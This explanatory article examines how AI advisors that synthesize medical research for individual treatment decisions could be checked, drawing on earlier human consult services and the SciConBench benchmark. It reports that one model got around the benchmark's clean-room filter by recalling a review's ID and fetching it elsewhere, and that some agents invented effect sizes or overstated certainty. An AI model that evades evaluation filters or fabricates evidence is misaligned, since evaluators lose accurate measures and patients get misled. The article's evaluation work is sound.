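# Oversight of AI Advisors That Synthesize Research Literature for High-Stakes Personal Decisions

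## What an AI evidence advisor does and what checking it means

An AI evidence advisor is an AI system that finds research, combines it and gives one person a recommendation based on it. The recommendation is typically about medical treatment, such as whether to take a drug or have an operation. People who wanted such a recommendation used to have to read the studies themselves or find a professional who had read them, but chatbots now produce one in minutes. Overseeing such a system means checking whether its advice is sound, preferably before someone acts on it, and deciding who is responsible for checking.

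In an invented but ordinary case, a 61-year-old woman had a blood clot in her leg with no obvious cause, such as recent surgery. She has taken a blood thinner for six months, and her doctor says she can now stop or stay on it for good. Stopping raises her chance of another clot, which can travel to the lungs and kill her, while continuing raises her chance of a serious bleed. Her next appointment is five weeks away. She opens a chatbot, connects her medical records to it and asks what she should do based on the research.

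*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) breaks the system's job into steps: retrieve evidence, filter out what is irrelevant, reconcile conflicting findings, assess the quality of the evidence and write a conclusion. The system first has to turn her worry into a question it can search for. Medical researchers use a four-part template, PICO, for this: the population (adults who have finished treatment for a clot without a clear cause), the intervention (carrying on), the comparison (stopping) and the outcomes (new clots, major bleeds, death). The system then runs its searches. In Jung and colleagues' test setup, a search returned ten results by default, and a smaller model condensed each web page before the main model saw it. If somebody has already published a good review of the question, the system may find it and repeat its conclusion,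 which is much easier than weighing the trials itself. Finally, the system has to fit the answer to her. Her records show a stomach bleed eight years ago, and it has to decide how much that matters. It writes a few paragraphs with links and recommends that she carry on at a lower dose.

Any of these steps can go wrong, and the finished text reads much the same either way.

### The basic terms

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets a treatment and who does not. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so if one does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. Single trials are often small, and they disagree, so a systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on a defined question by a stated method. The best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes them in its own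 database. Each Cochrane review draws on a few to hundreds of publications and ends in a conclusion about a paragraph long. Jung and colleagues counted 9,107 Cochrane reviews in force on 1 January 2026, but patients can ask many more questions than these reviews answer.

Reviewers also have to state the certainty of evidence, which is how sure they are that an estimated effect is close to the truth, given the quality and agreement of the studies. Most use a system called GRADE, which has four levels. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means it is probably close but could be substantially different. "Low" means their confidence is limited and the true effect may well be substantially different, and "very low" means it probably is. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials had flaws, contradicted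 each other, studied patients unlike those the review concerns, or were too small, or if trials with less favorable results seem to have gone unpublished. Evidence from studies that only observed what happened to people starts at low, but reviewers occasionally raise the rating, for instance when the effect is very large.

Certainty of evidence is different from an advisor's confidence, because an advisor can be confident, and right, that the evidence on a question is poor. Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that turn out to be right. A well-calibrated advisor is correct in nine out of ten answers it gives with 90% confidence. A confident error is a wrong statement or recommendation given without any sign of doubt. The chatbot would make a confident error if it told the woman that studies clearly support a lower dose for people like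 her when the trials had excluded anyone with an earlier stomach bleed, even if every link in its answer worked.

Two more terms come from research on hospital software. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, such as an alert that two drugs interact. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss something the system did not flag.

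### Who uses these systems

Some of the products serve the public. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a waiting list on 7 January 2026. Users can connect medical records and wellness apps, then ask the chatbot questions, including through web search and a "deep research" mode that works through many sources and writes a report. OpenAI's launch statement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, and a partnership with the startup HealthEx lets patients ask Claude about their own records (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). Claude for Healthcare can also connect to PubMed, a database of over 35 million pieces of biomedical literature, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

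OpenAI released its product to US adults in general on 23 July, as Health in ChatGPT. The disclaimer seems slightly at odds with the advertised uses. OpenAI writes in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that its strongest health model can "consider the factors across options a doctor discussed", which is roughly what the woman with the clot wants.

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Those questions cover everything from lab results to exercise routines, so the number of people who ask what the research says about a treatment may be far lower. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), based on a March 2026 poll, found that 32% of US adults had turned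 to a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but some, particularly younger adults, had trouble affording or getting care. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most among people aged 45 and over and first-time users. It also reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who are the least likely to have a doctor who could check the answer.

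OpenEvidence is for clinicians, who need the identification number that the US government issues to licensed providers to sign up. The core product is free and funded by advertising from drug and device companies, and the company licenses content from leading journals, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 4 December that the company was offering hospitals free deployment inside the electronic health record across their whole systems.

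The best data on its use come from a study in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 clinicians sent about 271 million questions, or about 285 each. Of those clinicians, 556,200 were physicians. The company had told NBC News in the spring that about 650,000 American physicians used the service, so either the study missed some or the company overstated the number. Doctors within ten years of graduation used it most in proportion to their numbers.

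The kinds of questions doctors ask matter more here than the number of doctors asking. In the JAMA study, a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. The medical education site Iamedicale notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026) that most published tests of these tools have measured performance on diagnosis and exam questions, so their reliability in choosing a drug or dose remains largely unknown. The JAMA study measured use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or whether any patient did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the platform. These ties justify some care with the study, though the counts seem hard to distort.

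### Why the advice is hard to check

The woman with the clot asked the advisor because she cannot tell a sound reading of the trials from an unsound one herself. People seek much expert advice for the same reason, but a patient who relies on a doctor relies on someone with a licence, colleagues and a reputation to lose.

Waiting to see how things turn out is a poor way to check the advice, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the system had told her to stop the drug. The advice is sound if her chance of another clot in the next year is 2 in 100 and bad if it is 10 in 100, and the two are equally likely at the outset. A year without a clot would happen 98 times in 100 if the advice was sound and 90 times in 100 if it was bad. Such a year would therefore raise the probability that the advice was sound from 50% to only 98/(98 + 90), or about 52%, so she would have learned almost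 nothing by waiting. She would learn more from a clot, which is five times as likely under the bad advice and would raise the probability that the advice was bad to 83%. But nine out of ten people who got the bad advice would have no clot that year, and would probably be satisfied with it.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). These users may well be right, but they are not in a position to know whether they are.

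A year is also too short for many decisions. A drug that prevents heart attacks may take a decade to benefit a particular patient, if it ever does. Even then, no one can observe the heart attack that was prevented, or how the same patient would have fared with the other choice.

Even a disastrous outcome can leave it unclear whether an AI's advice caused the harm. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports his allegations that ChatGPT dismissed his dizziness and blood pressure swings, that he put off treatment for about six weeks, and that he then nearly died of a clot in the lungs. The allegations concern advice about symptoms, not a reading of research. Asked about the suit, OpenAI's head of health products replied that treating chatbots as the whole story behind people's medical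 decisions oversimplifies things. Someone will have to work out what Winters would have done without the chatbot, which can't be determined from the outcome alone.

A check has to compare the advice itself with the evidence available at the time. Jung and colleagues do this by splitting an AI system's conclusion into single statements and comparing each with the Cochrane review on the same question. They calculate two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of statements that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports six statements out of ten and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that appear in the AI system's answer. Both scores are necessary because an answer can contain only true statements and still omit a risk such as bleeding.

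Checking an advisor's statements is difficult even when the right answer is available. Two experts who judged statements against the same reviews agreed only 69% of the time on precision and 83% on recall. This comparison also doesn't test the recommendation. The woman may dread a bleed more than a clot, and someone with identical records may feel the reverse. They could sensibly make different choices from the same evidence, so an advisor that never asks about such preferences can report every trial correctly and still give one of them bad advice.

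### Who could do the checking

There are four candidates: the user, a clinician, other software and an institution.

The user knows things that nobody else does. OpenAI warns that connected records can be out of date and may, for instance, still list a drug she has stopped taking, which she is the one to notice. She can also follow the links. On its product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, Anthropic promises answers traceable to their source "so you can verify before you act". But finding a source is easier than judging whether it supports the advice. According to Iamedicale, the editorial that accompanied the JAMA study made the point that a reference doesn't guarantee that the system interpreted it properly or that it applies to the patient at hand.

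A clinician can judge more of this, but may never see the answer. Neither ChatGPT Health nor Claude for Healthcare has a clinician reviewing responses in real time, according to Epstein Becker Green, so the woman's doctor will see the advice only if she brings it along. With OpenEvidence, the user is always a clinician. Yet depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions in the JAMA study fell outside the clinician's own field. These figures should be treated as approximate, because a language model classified the questions and the highest share was in emergency medicine, where doctors see a bit of everything. Still, clinicians often consult the tool on subjects where they are least able to correct it, and Iamedicale predicts that this will increase automation bias.

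Other software can check every answer cheaply, which no human can. It might confirm that a cited paper exists, compare a claim with the paper's text, or grade the evidence. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added a feature that uses GRADE to rate medical literature in real time, according to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). GRADE relies on people's judgement about a whole body of studies, so an automated grade also needs checking. A checker that resembles the advisor may also miss the same errors.

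Institutions include hospitals, regulators, professional bodies and courts. An institution can put thousands of questions to a system and count the errors, as Jung and colleagues did at a university, and it can refuse to buy a product or allow it on the market. But it cannot see the particular answer an individual user received. Hospital-wide deployment may change who checks these systems, since a hospital that turns on OpenEvidence for all its staff makes a choice that each doctor used to make alone.

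Most of the evidence on how well any of these checks work comes from health, where there are trials, Cochrane reviews to compare answers with, and decades of research on how clinicians use software. People also ask chatbots about custody disputes and pensions, and whether the health findings apply there depends on three things. First, there must be research relevant to the decision and a trusted summary of it to compare the advice with. Pensions partly meet this condition, but custody disputes depend more on the statutes and earlier rulings that bind the local court than on the size of an average effect. Second, the effects must stay much the same from year to year, as a drug's do, whereas an investment strategy can stop working once enough people follow it. Third, clients must treat the advice as patients and doctors do. This seems the safest of the three assumptions, because deferring to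 a fluent machine has more to do with people than with medicine, but it needs testing on people with a lawsuit or a pension at stake.

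## How human research services for individual patients were checked

Before chatbots, some patients and doctors could order answers from a personalized evidence service, in which people researched the literature or patient records to answer a question about one patient. The woman with the clot would probably have had no access to one, since these services worked for doctors or charged thousands of dollars. Their staff did by hand much of what an AI evidence advisor does now, and researchers tested two of the services in randomized trials. Clinicians in both trials liked the answers, but neither trial measured whether the answers were correct.

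### Librarians in intensive care

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran a Clinical Informatics Consult Service for its intensive care units. Clinicians sent in questions, and a librarian with training in medical research answered each one within half a day to a week. Each answer included the search strategy, the references, a short list of full articles, and a written synthesis and critique of the research (Kelson 2009, *Clinical Informatics Consult Service Positively Affects Some Clinical Decisions in the ICU*). A doctor who doubted the synthesis could check it by reviewing the search strategy and reading the main papers.

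Mulvaney, Bickman and colleagues (2008), in *A randomized effectiveness trial of a clinical informatics consult service*, tested whether librarians' answers changed what clinicians did. Staff in four units made 299 valid requests between August 2004 and March 2006. The researchers randomly assigned 146 requests to receive a librarian's answer and 153 to receive none. Clinicians in both groups could still search for themselves, and they could opt out of the no-answer group, which they did for about 10% of requests. Afterwards they filled in an online form about the effect of the information, returning 226 forms (76%).

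According to Kelson, the groups did not differ in the immediate impact of the information, in how many articles clinicians read or in how often they consulted colleagues. Clinicians who got the librarian's answer were more satisfied and expected it to matter more in future. Of the specific actions on the form, only the use of a new or different treatment differed significantly. The odds of reporting it were 8.19 times as high with the service (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 64.00).

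That interval runs from almost no effect to an enormous one, which suggests that very few requests in the no-answer group, perhaps only one, led to a new treatment. This was also the only significant difference among several possible actions, and the more actions a form lists, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance. The trial's abstract reports a greater "actual and potential impact" on clinical actions, which is hard to reconcile with Kelson's account of the immediate impact. Kelson also notes that the trial report gives no calculation of how many requests were needed, so the trial may have been too small to detect real effects.

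All of this is based on what clinicians reported about themselves. The original plan, recorded in the trial's registration (reproduced by Veeva), was to compare the care clinicians intended to give with the care they gave. That comparison would have shown whether the answers changed treatment, but not whether the change was right.

Clinicians did their own searches after 70% of requests when they received the librarian's answer, but after only 37% when they didn't. This is odd, because a ready-made answer should reduce the need to search. Kelson calls the reasons unclear, but if the effect is real, it is the opposite of the automation bias that researchers have found in experiments with software.

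### Answers while the patient waits

The second trial took place in family practices in Ontario, where the librarians worked much faster. *Just-in-Time Information Improved Decision-Making in Primary Care* (McGowan, Hogg and colleagues, 2008) describes a service that let a doctor type a question into a BlackBerry and get an answer before the patient left. Three librarians and a library student, all trained in searching and appraising research, looked for one high-quality source and sent the information with its citation. If they found conflicting information, they sent both sources.

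The project taught the doctors to phrase questions in the PICO form. The librarians turned away questions about drug doses and any that would take more than 20 minutes. About 85% of the remaining questions were of the simplest kind.

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 88 participants, nearly all of them physicians, sent in 1,889 questions. The librarians answered every one without knowing which answers would go out. Software then blocked the answers to a random quarter of the questions (472) and let the other 1,417 through. When an answer was blocked, the participant got a message within a minute that none was coming. A day after each question, the participant filled in a survey and had to choose one of ten ratings for the information.

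The librarians took an average of 13.7 minutes per question. Doctors took 20.3 minutes when they looked for an answer themselves, and their time cost about three times as much. Doctors rated 63% of the librarians' answers as having a highly positive impact, compared with 14.9% for questions they handled on their own.

This gap overstates how much better the librarians were at finding answers. Doctors looked for answers to only 40.5% of the blocked questions, and most of the bad ratings in that group were for "too little or no information", so the trial largely compared an answer with no answer. The doctors gave 70 highly positive ratings in that group. If all 70 were for the 191 or so blocked questions they looked into, the share was 37%. That is still well below 63%, so the librarians probably did provide something useful. But the doctors knew who had supplied the information when they rated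 it, and by then they had been using the service for a year.

Doctors rated none of the 1,417 librarian answers as potentially harmful, but this does not show that the answers were safe.

They gave no such rating to the blocked questions either, so the scale recorded no harm at all. The doctors had asked because they did not know the answer, and they gave their ratings a day later, before most harm could show. They could also choose only one rating. A doctor who had just learned something false would most likely have ticked "I learned something new or updated my knowledge", the most common rating for the librarians' answers.

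McGowan and colleagues could have checked accuracy by having experts grade a sample of the librarians' answers against systematic reviews, much as Jung and colleagues later did with AI systems. The service kept its answers in a searchable database, and the librarians had answered even the questions that the software blocked. But the researchers designed the trial to test whether librarians could save doctors time and help them make decisions, and its measures fit that purpose.

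### MetaMed

MetaMed sold research directly to patients. Michael Vassar, a former president of an AI research organisation called the Singularity Institute, founded it in 2012 with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others. Peter Thiel invested $500,000. The company closed in 2015.

A client first talked to a case manager, who collected the medical records and helped work out the right questions. Researchers and doctors then reviewed the literature and looked for signs of funding and publication bias. After about two weeks, the client got a ten-page report to go through with their own doctor, according to Pogorelc's *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. VentureBeat reported rates of about $400 an hour for a doctor and $200 for a senior researcher, including a consultation to discuss the results. WBUR's *A New Kind Of Second Opinion* (2013) put the average bill at $3,000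 to $5,000 and the largest at $250,000. The Next Web (2013) noted that insurance typically did not cover the service.

There is little evidence that the reports were any good. WBUR interviewed one client, the psychologist Sandor Gardos, who had seen 80 experts without getting a diagnosis. Gardos got a working diagnosis and a treatment through MetaMed, and said it was the only thing that had helped. This account may well be true, but a radio programme is unlikely to feature a client whose report was wrong.

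Many of MetaMed's staff came from the rationalist movement, whose members try to reduce errors in their own reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Rah Second Opinions* that being "self-avowed rationalists" did not seem to offer much protection, though he wanted more people to get second opinions and hoped the company would succeed. An outsider could have tested the service by sending MetaMed cases with known answers and grading the reports, instead of relying on the staff's reasoning habits.

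Two insiders later wrote about what went wrong. One of them, Sarah Constantin, who ran research at the company, thought it had been fairly successful at finding cases where standard care lagged behind the science. Her examples in *Personalized Medicine For Real* include higher doses of a gout drug and mirrors to treat phantom limb pain. The list is an insider's judgement, and deciding whether standard care is wrong in each case would itself require weighing the evidence. The team had also hoped to catch doctors' mistakes, but the only obviously wrong treatments it saw were among patients whose money troubles had forced them into worse care.

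Constantin also regrets having been too embarrassed, as a layperson in medicine, to approach prominent doctors and biologists, who were best placed to spot errors in the reports. An attempt to automate diagnosis failed because the answer depended heavily on how someone framed the problem, and framing it took too much human work to be practical. Language models now do much of that framing.

MetaMed's chief executive, Zvi Mowshowitz, complained instead that clients judged a report by whether it looked expensive. Blogging as thezvi, he wrote in *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing* that the company needed more than forty cases to realise this. One client had hoped to buy something like a colourful packet they showed the team, which was out of date and lacked the information they needed. MetaMed began to put more of its effort into layout and into doctors who spoke with authority.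 Mowshowitz believes the research itself was good, but concedes that "we will never know for sure".

If that account is right, client satisfaction was a nearly useless check on accuracy. That would also be a bad sign for AI advisors, which can produce a polished report at almost no cost.

Tallinn later said that MetaMed had not handled enough cases to learn from them. If one report in twenty contained a serious error, forty reports would contain two on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Even a team that checked every report perfectly could not have told a 5% error rate from a much lower one.

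### Services that analyze patient records

Sometimes there are no relevant trials. If the trials of a blood thinner left out people with an earlier stomach bleed, even a perfect search for the woman with the clot will not show how such people fared, but a hospital's records might.

Stanford built a service to answer this kind of question. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan et al., 2019) describes its team of three: a physician trained in informatics who talks to the doctor asking the question, a data specialist who finds similar patients in the records, and a data scientist who runs the statistics. The doctor receives a report with the results and a clinical interpretation that explains their limits. In one consult, a doctor asked whether patients with a mildly raised level of certain antibody fragments in the blood go on to develop cancer. The team compared 760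 of these patients with 1,012 who had normal results, and found that the patients with raised levels developed blood cancers sooner or more often.

Gombar and colleagues estimated the cost at about $550 per consult, but their figures of $600,000 a year and 15 to 20 consults a week imply about $580 to $770.

The main danger in such work is confounding. Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so patients who got a drug may have been healthier from the start. A poster by Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, *Delivering on-demand evidence via an informatics consultation service*, lists checks under the heading "What we use to not be wrong". They include software diagnostics on the data, repeating the analysis in several datasets, and three others that need some explanation.

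A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot plausibly affect. If an analysis finds that people on a blood thinner get fewer ingrown toenails, something other than the drug must differ between the groups. The team can run many such controls to see how large its false effects tend to be, then adjust its main results accordingly.

An E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), and for a ratio below 1, the formula uses the inverse. If a treatment seems to reduce the risk of death with a risk ratio of 0.61, the inverse is 1.64 and the E-value is about 2.7. Frailty could then explain the whole effect if, after the analysis's existing adjustments, it was 2.7 times as common among untreated patients and made death 2.7 times as likely.

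The last check is an in-person debrief, where the doctor can object that the patients in the analysis are not much like the one in the clinic, which statistics cannot establish.

Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) report in *Using Aggregate Patient Data at the Bedside via an On-Demand Consultation Service* that the first 100 requests informed the care of individual patients and changed some of the institution's practices. As with the librarians, influence on care doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

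The 0.61 comes from a British prototype. Lai, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions*, asked whether patients with both an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation and a scarred liver should take warfarin, a blood thinner. The heart condition is a reason to take it and the liver condition a reason not to. They found no randomized trials in such patients, so they turned to three other kinds of evidence:

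- **Earlier observational studies.** Four studies together gave a hazard ratio for stroke of 0.71. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, and below 1 it favours warfarin. But the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.29, so warfarin might also have raised the risk.
- **Health records.** Out of 3.9 million adults, 1,022 were eligible. After matching on 22 characteristics, the team compared 235 people who started warfarin with 526 who did not. The hazard ratio was 0.61 for death and 0.27 for stroke.
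- **Genetics.** People whose genes predict more vitamin K1, which warfarin counteracts, had slightly more strokes. Only one of four statistical methods found this for strokes overall, and the data came from the general population.

Lai and colleagues see "broad concordance" in these results. That seems generous, since two of the three are weak and the strongest is open to confounding, as they acknowledge. The E-value above treats their hazard ratio as a risk ratio. When deaths are common, this makes the result look more robust than it is. Lai and colleagues also had no data on bleeding, one of the two main risks to weigh for the woman with the clot.

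Nobody had used the prototype in live care. In a survey of 34 clinicians, 79% thought they should have such a service, but only 18% thought they needed the details of the evidence in the clinic, which suggests most would have acted on the summary. One clinician warned that regulators and guideline writers would require replication and quality assurance of evidence produced this fast.

### What an AI service could copy

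An AI evidence advisor could easily imitate much of this. It could show its search strategy, as the Vanderbilt librarians did, and give both sources when they conflict. It could also refuse the questions it handles worst, as the Ontario librarians refused questions about doses, though a company that wants users has less reason to turn users away. An advisor that analyzes records could run negative controls and E-values on every question, since these require only computation.

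Evaluators could also use negative controls to test advisors that only read the literature. They could ask about treatments that good trials have shown not to work, or about patients whom no trial has included, and count how often the advisor reports a benefit anyway. In 2021, a question about warfarin for people with scarred livers would have been a good test, because there were no trials and the correct answer began by saying so.

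The conversations are much harder to copy. MetaMed's case managers, Stanford's debriefs and the interpreting physician were practical because there were few cases. *Integrating Best Evidence into Patient Care* (Williams and Giuse, 2009) reports that even Vanderbilt's service had to find a more scalable approach through the electronic record once it became popular. At the Ontario librarians' pace, answering the 271 million questions in the JAMA study of OpenEvidence would have taken about 62 million hours.

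A large service has enough cases to measure its error rate, which MetaMed did not. Experts could check one answer in 10,000, or about 27,000 answers. At the same pace, that would take about 6,200 hours, or three to four people working for a year, and hard questions would take longer to check properly. Unlike such an audit, a debrief would have given someone the chance to ask the woman with the clot about her stomach bleed before she decided.

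## How studies become a recommendation, and where errors enter

An audit can count an advisor's errors, but fixing them requires knowing which step produced them. An AI evidence advisor frames a question, searches for studies, selects some of them, judges their quality, combines their results, fits the outcome to one person and words the advice. If it got each of these seven steps right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps were independent, only about 70% of its answers would be free of error. In practice the steps are not independent, because each uses the output of the one before. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *DeepER-Med* that a misread question or an incomplete search can persist through all the searches and summaries that follow.

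### Framing the question and searching

Framing turns a worry, and perhaps a medical record, into a question that studies can answer. For the woman with the clot, an advisor could settle on "Do blood thinners prevent further clots?" They do, but the question leaves out bleeding, the main reason to stop. The advisor could also look for trials in anyone who has had a clot, including people whose clot followed an operation. Those people are less likely to have another one, so an average that includes them would understate her risk of another clot if she stopped. Either mistake could leave the advisor answering the wrong question, even if it made no errors afterward.

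DeepER-Med, a research system built mainly at the US National Institutes of Health, splits a question into smaller ones before it searches. On one set of biomedical questions, it got 79.2% right with this step and 74.4% without it. Those questions were already worded as a researcher would word them, so this step may matter more for a patient who describes a worry in their own words.

The search takes the question and returns a list of candidate studies, but it can miss many that belong there. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems the question and eligibility rules of an existing systematic review and asked for newer trials that belonged in it, counting only each system's thirty best candidates. Language models with a PubMed search found under 3% of these trials. The team's own system, which also follows citations and searches drug and disease databases, found 44%.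 The team also designed the test, so the gap may be inflated, but even the best system missed more than half of the trials. The underlying models date from 2025, and newer ones may well search better.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, read logs from such systems and catalogued their recurring errors. Some agents stop searching before they have enough evidence. Others rely on the snippets in the search results without opening the page, or open the right page and then ignore what is on it. Users can't see these errors in the finished text, which can read as complete even when a trial is missing.

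### Selecting and appraising the studies

Selection keeps the candidate studies that fit the question. Cochrane reviewers write down their eligibility rules before they search, which makes it harder to keep only the trials they like. An AI advisor may have no such rules, or none that a user can inspect. Jung and colleagues found in logs that some agents opened older studies instead of newer and better ones, and some picked studies of the wrong patients or treatments.

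A recommendation can also rest on a retracted study. A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, for example because the researchers made an honest mistake or someone invented the data. The notice appears on the journal's website, but copies elsewhere on the web may lack it. A systematic review from before the retraction may still include the paper's numbers. A language model may also have learned the finding from text written before the retraction, and can then repeat it without searching. Comparing the cited papers with a list of retractions is simple, but it only catches cases where the advisor cites the retracted paper directly.

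Appraisal means judging how certain the evidence from the selected studies is, for example by giving it a GRADE rating. Jung and colleagues give an example about the DASH diet, an eating plan meant to lower blood pressure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the diet reduced both cardiovascular risk factors and disease more than usual eating habits did. The Cochrane review called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the evidence low to very low because the trials were small, short and at high risk of bias. Gemini's answer presented the effects on risk factors and disease as equally well supported. A trial can show within weeks that a diet lowers blood pressure, but showing that it reduces deaths takes years and thousands of participants.

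### Combining the results

Reviewers then combine the separate results into one estimate with a range of uncertainty. They usually do this by meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger trials count for more.

Suppose that trials A, B and C each gave 500 people a drug and 500 people a dummy pill, and counted heart attacks (the numbers are invented):

| Trial | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks with the dummy pill |
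|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 48 | 52 |
| C | 20 | 50 |
| All three | 118 | 152 |
| A and B only | 98 | 102 |

All the groups are the same size, so adding the counts is accurate enough. With all three trials, the risk ratio is 118/152, or 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.98. The drug seems to prevent about a fifth of heart attacks. If the journal retracts trial C, the ratio becomes 98/102, or 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.25, and the remaining trials no longer give good evidence that the drug prevents heart attacks. A careful reviewer would have worried about trial C before the retraction because its result differs so sharply from the other two.

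An advisor that writes prose from summaries of web pages may never do this sum and may instead describe whichever trial it read first. Yu and colleagues list this as a typical error of research agents, which rely on early or prominent sources and ignore conflicts with others. The agents also fill gaps with claims that none of their sources support. Jung and colleagues found that some agents reported precise effect sizes that appeared in nothing they had retrieved.

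The most alarming errors get the direction of an effect wrong, but they can be hard to identify. In an example about bleeding in the brain, OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve the chance of a good recovery and may reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as a wrong direction of effect. But the system wrote about early open surgery, and the review's conclusion covers clot removal in general, so both could be true. If so, the system made an error of selection by answering a narrower question than the one it got, which would still mislead a patient's family.

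### Fitting the result to one person

A meta-analysis produces an average effect, and the patient needs to know what the treatment would do for her. For most treatments, the relative effect is fairly similar across patients while the starting risk differs a great deal. The benefit is then a simple product:

events prevented per 100 people = baseline risk per 100 people × relative reduction

If a treatment cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it lowers a baseline risk of 20% to 15%, preventing 5 heart attacks per 100 people treated. It lowers a baseline risk of 2% to 1.5%, preventing 0.5 per 100, so 200 people have to take it for one to benefit. "Cuts your risk by a quarter" is true at both baselines, but the benefit is ten times larger for people who start at 20%.

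Now suppose the treatment also causes one extra serious bleed per 100 people, whatever their risk of a heart attack. It then prevents five heart attacks for each bleed it causes in the high-risk group, but only one for every two bleeds in the low-risk group. If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the treatment breaks even at a baseline risk of 4%, since a quarter of 4% is 1%. For someone who considers a bleed half as bad, it breaks even at 2%. So two people with the same 3% risk could both read the trials correctly and should still make different choices if they weigh bleeds in these two ways.

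Errors can enter through every number in this calculation. An advisor might take the baseline risk from the trials, whose participants may have been sicker than the user. It might compare a ten-year benefit with a one-year harm, or leave out the harm. For the woman with the clot, the old stomach bleed mostly changes the estimate of harm. If it doubled the extra bleeding in the example to 2 per 100, the break-even point would double to 8%. If an advisor mentioned the bleed but didn't adjust the numbers, its advice would only appear personalized.

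The formula also assumes that the relative effect really is the same for her. If the trials excluded people like her, nobody knows that.

### Wording the advice

In the last step, the AI advisor writes up the result in a few readable paragraphs, and it tends to drop qualifications. Suppose the trials had enrolled only adults under 75 with no history of bleeding. A summary might say that the drug "is safe for people who have had a clot". That omits the age limit and the bleeding exclusion, and it presents what happened to some past patients as a general fact about the drug.

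Jung and colleagues found many such overbroad conclusions. In one case, a Cochrane review reported that programmes to change the habits of children under 10 with obesity may slightly improve health-related quality of life. A Perplexity agent wrote that they "consistently improve secondary outcomes", including physical activity and diet. It replaced "may slightly" with "consistently" and grouped several outcomes under one claim, though each has its own evidence. Such errors are hard to catch because they are close to the truth. They are also a calibration problem, because they make the advisor sound more certain than it should.

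### SciConBench: can AI systems reach the reviewers' conclusion?

Jung and colleagues tested the middle of this process, from the search to the written conclusion, with a benchmark called SciConBench. A monthly update adds questions from new Cochrane reviews, and the total had grown to 9,214 by October 2026. A language model turned each review's stated objectives into a question, and the reviewers' conclusions became the answer key. Medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92 faithful to the review.

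The team combines precision (correctness) and recall (coverage) into one score, F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. F1 is low if either one is low. For example, an answer with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the simple average would be 0.5.

The team also ran the agents in a "clean room" to stop them from repeating the finished review. A filter removed Cochrane pages, anything with the review's title, and search results dated after the review's publication. DeepSeek-V4-Pro briefly got around the filter by recalling the review's identification number and requesting the article from another database, until the team closed the gap. The main test used 268 reviews that came out after the models' training data ended.

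| System | F1 with the review within reach | F1 with the review blocked |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity sonar-reasoning-pro | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | not tested |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | not tested |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | not tested |

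Every system that the team tested both with and without access to the review did worse without it. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse when it could search for everything except the review (0.300) than when it answered from memory (0.332).

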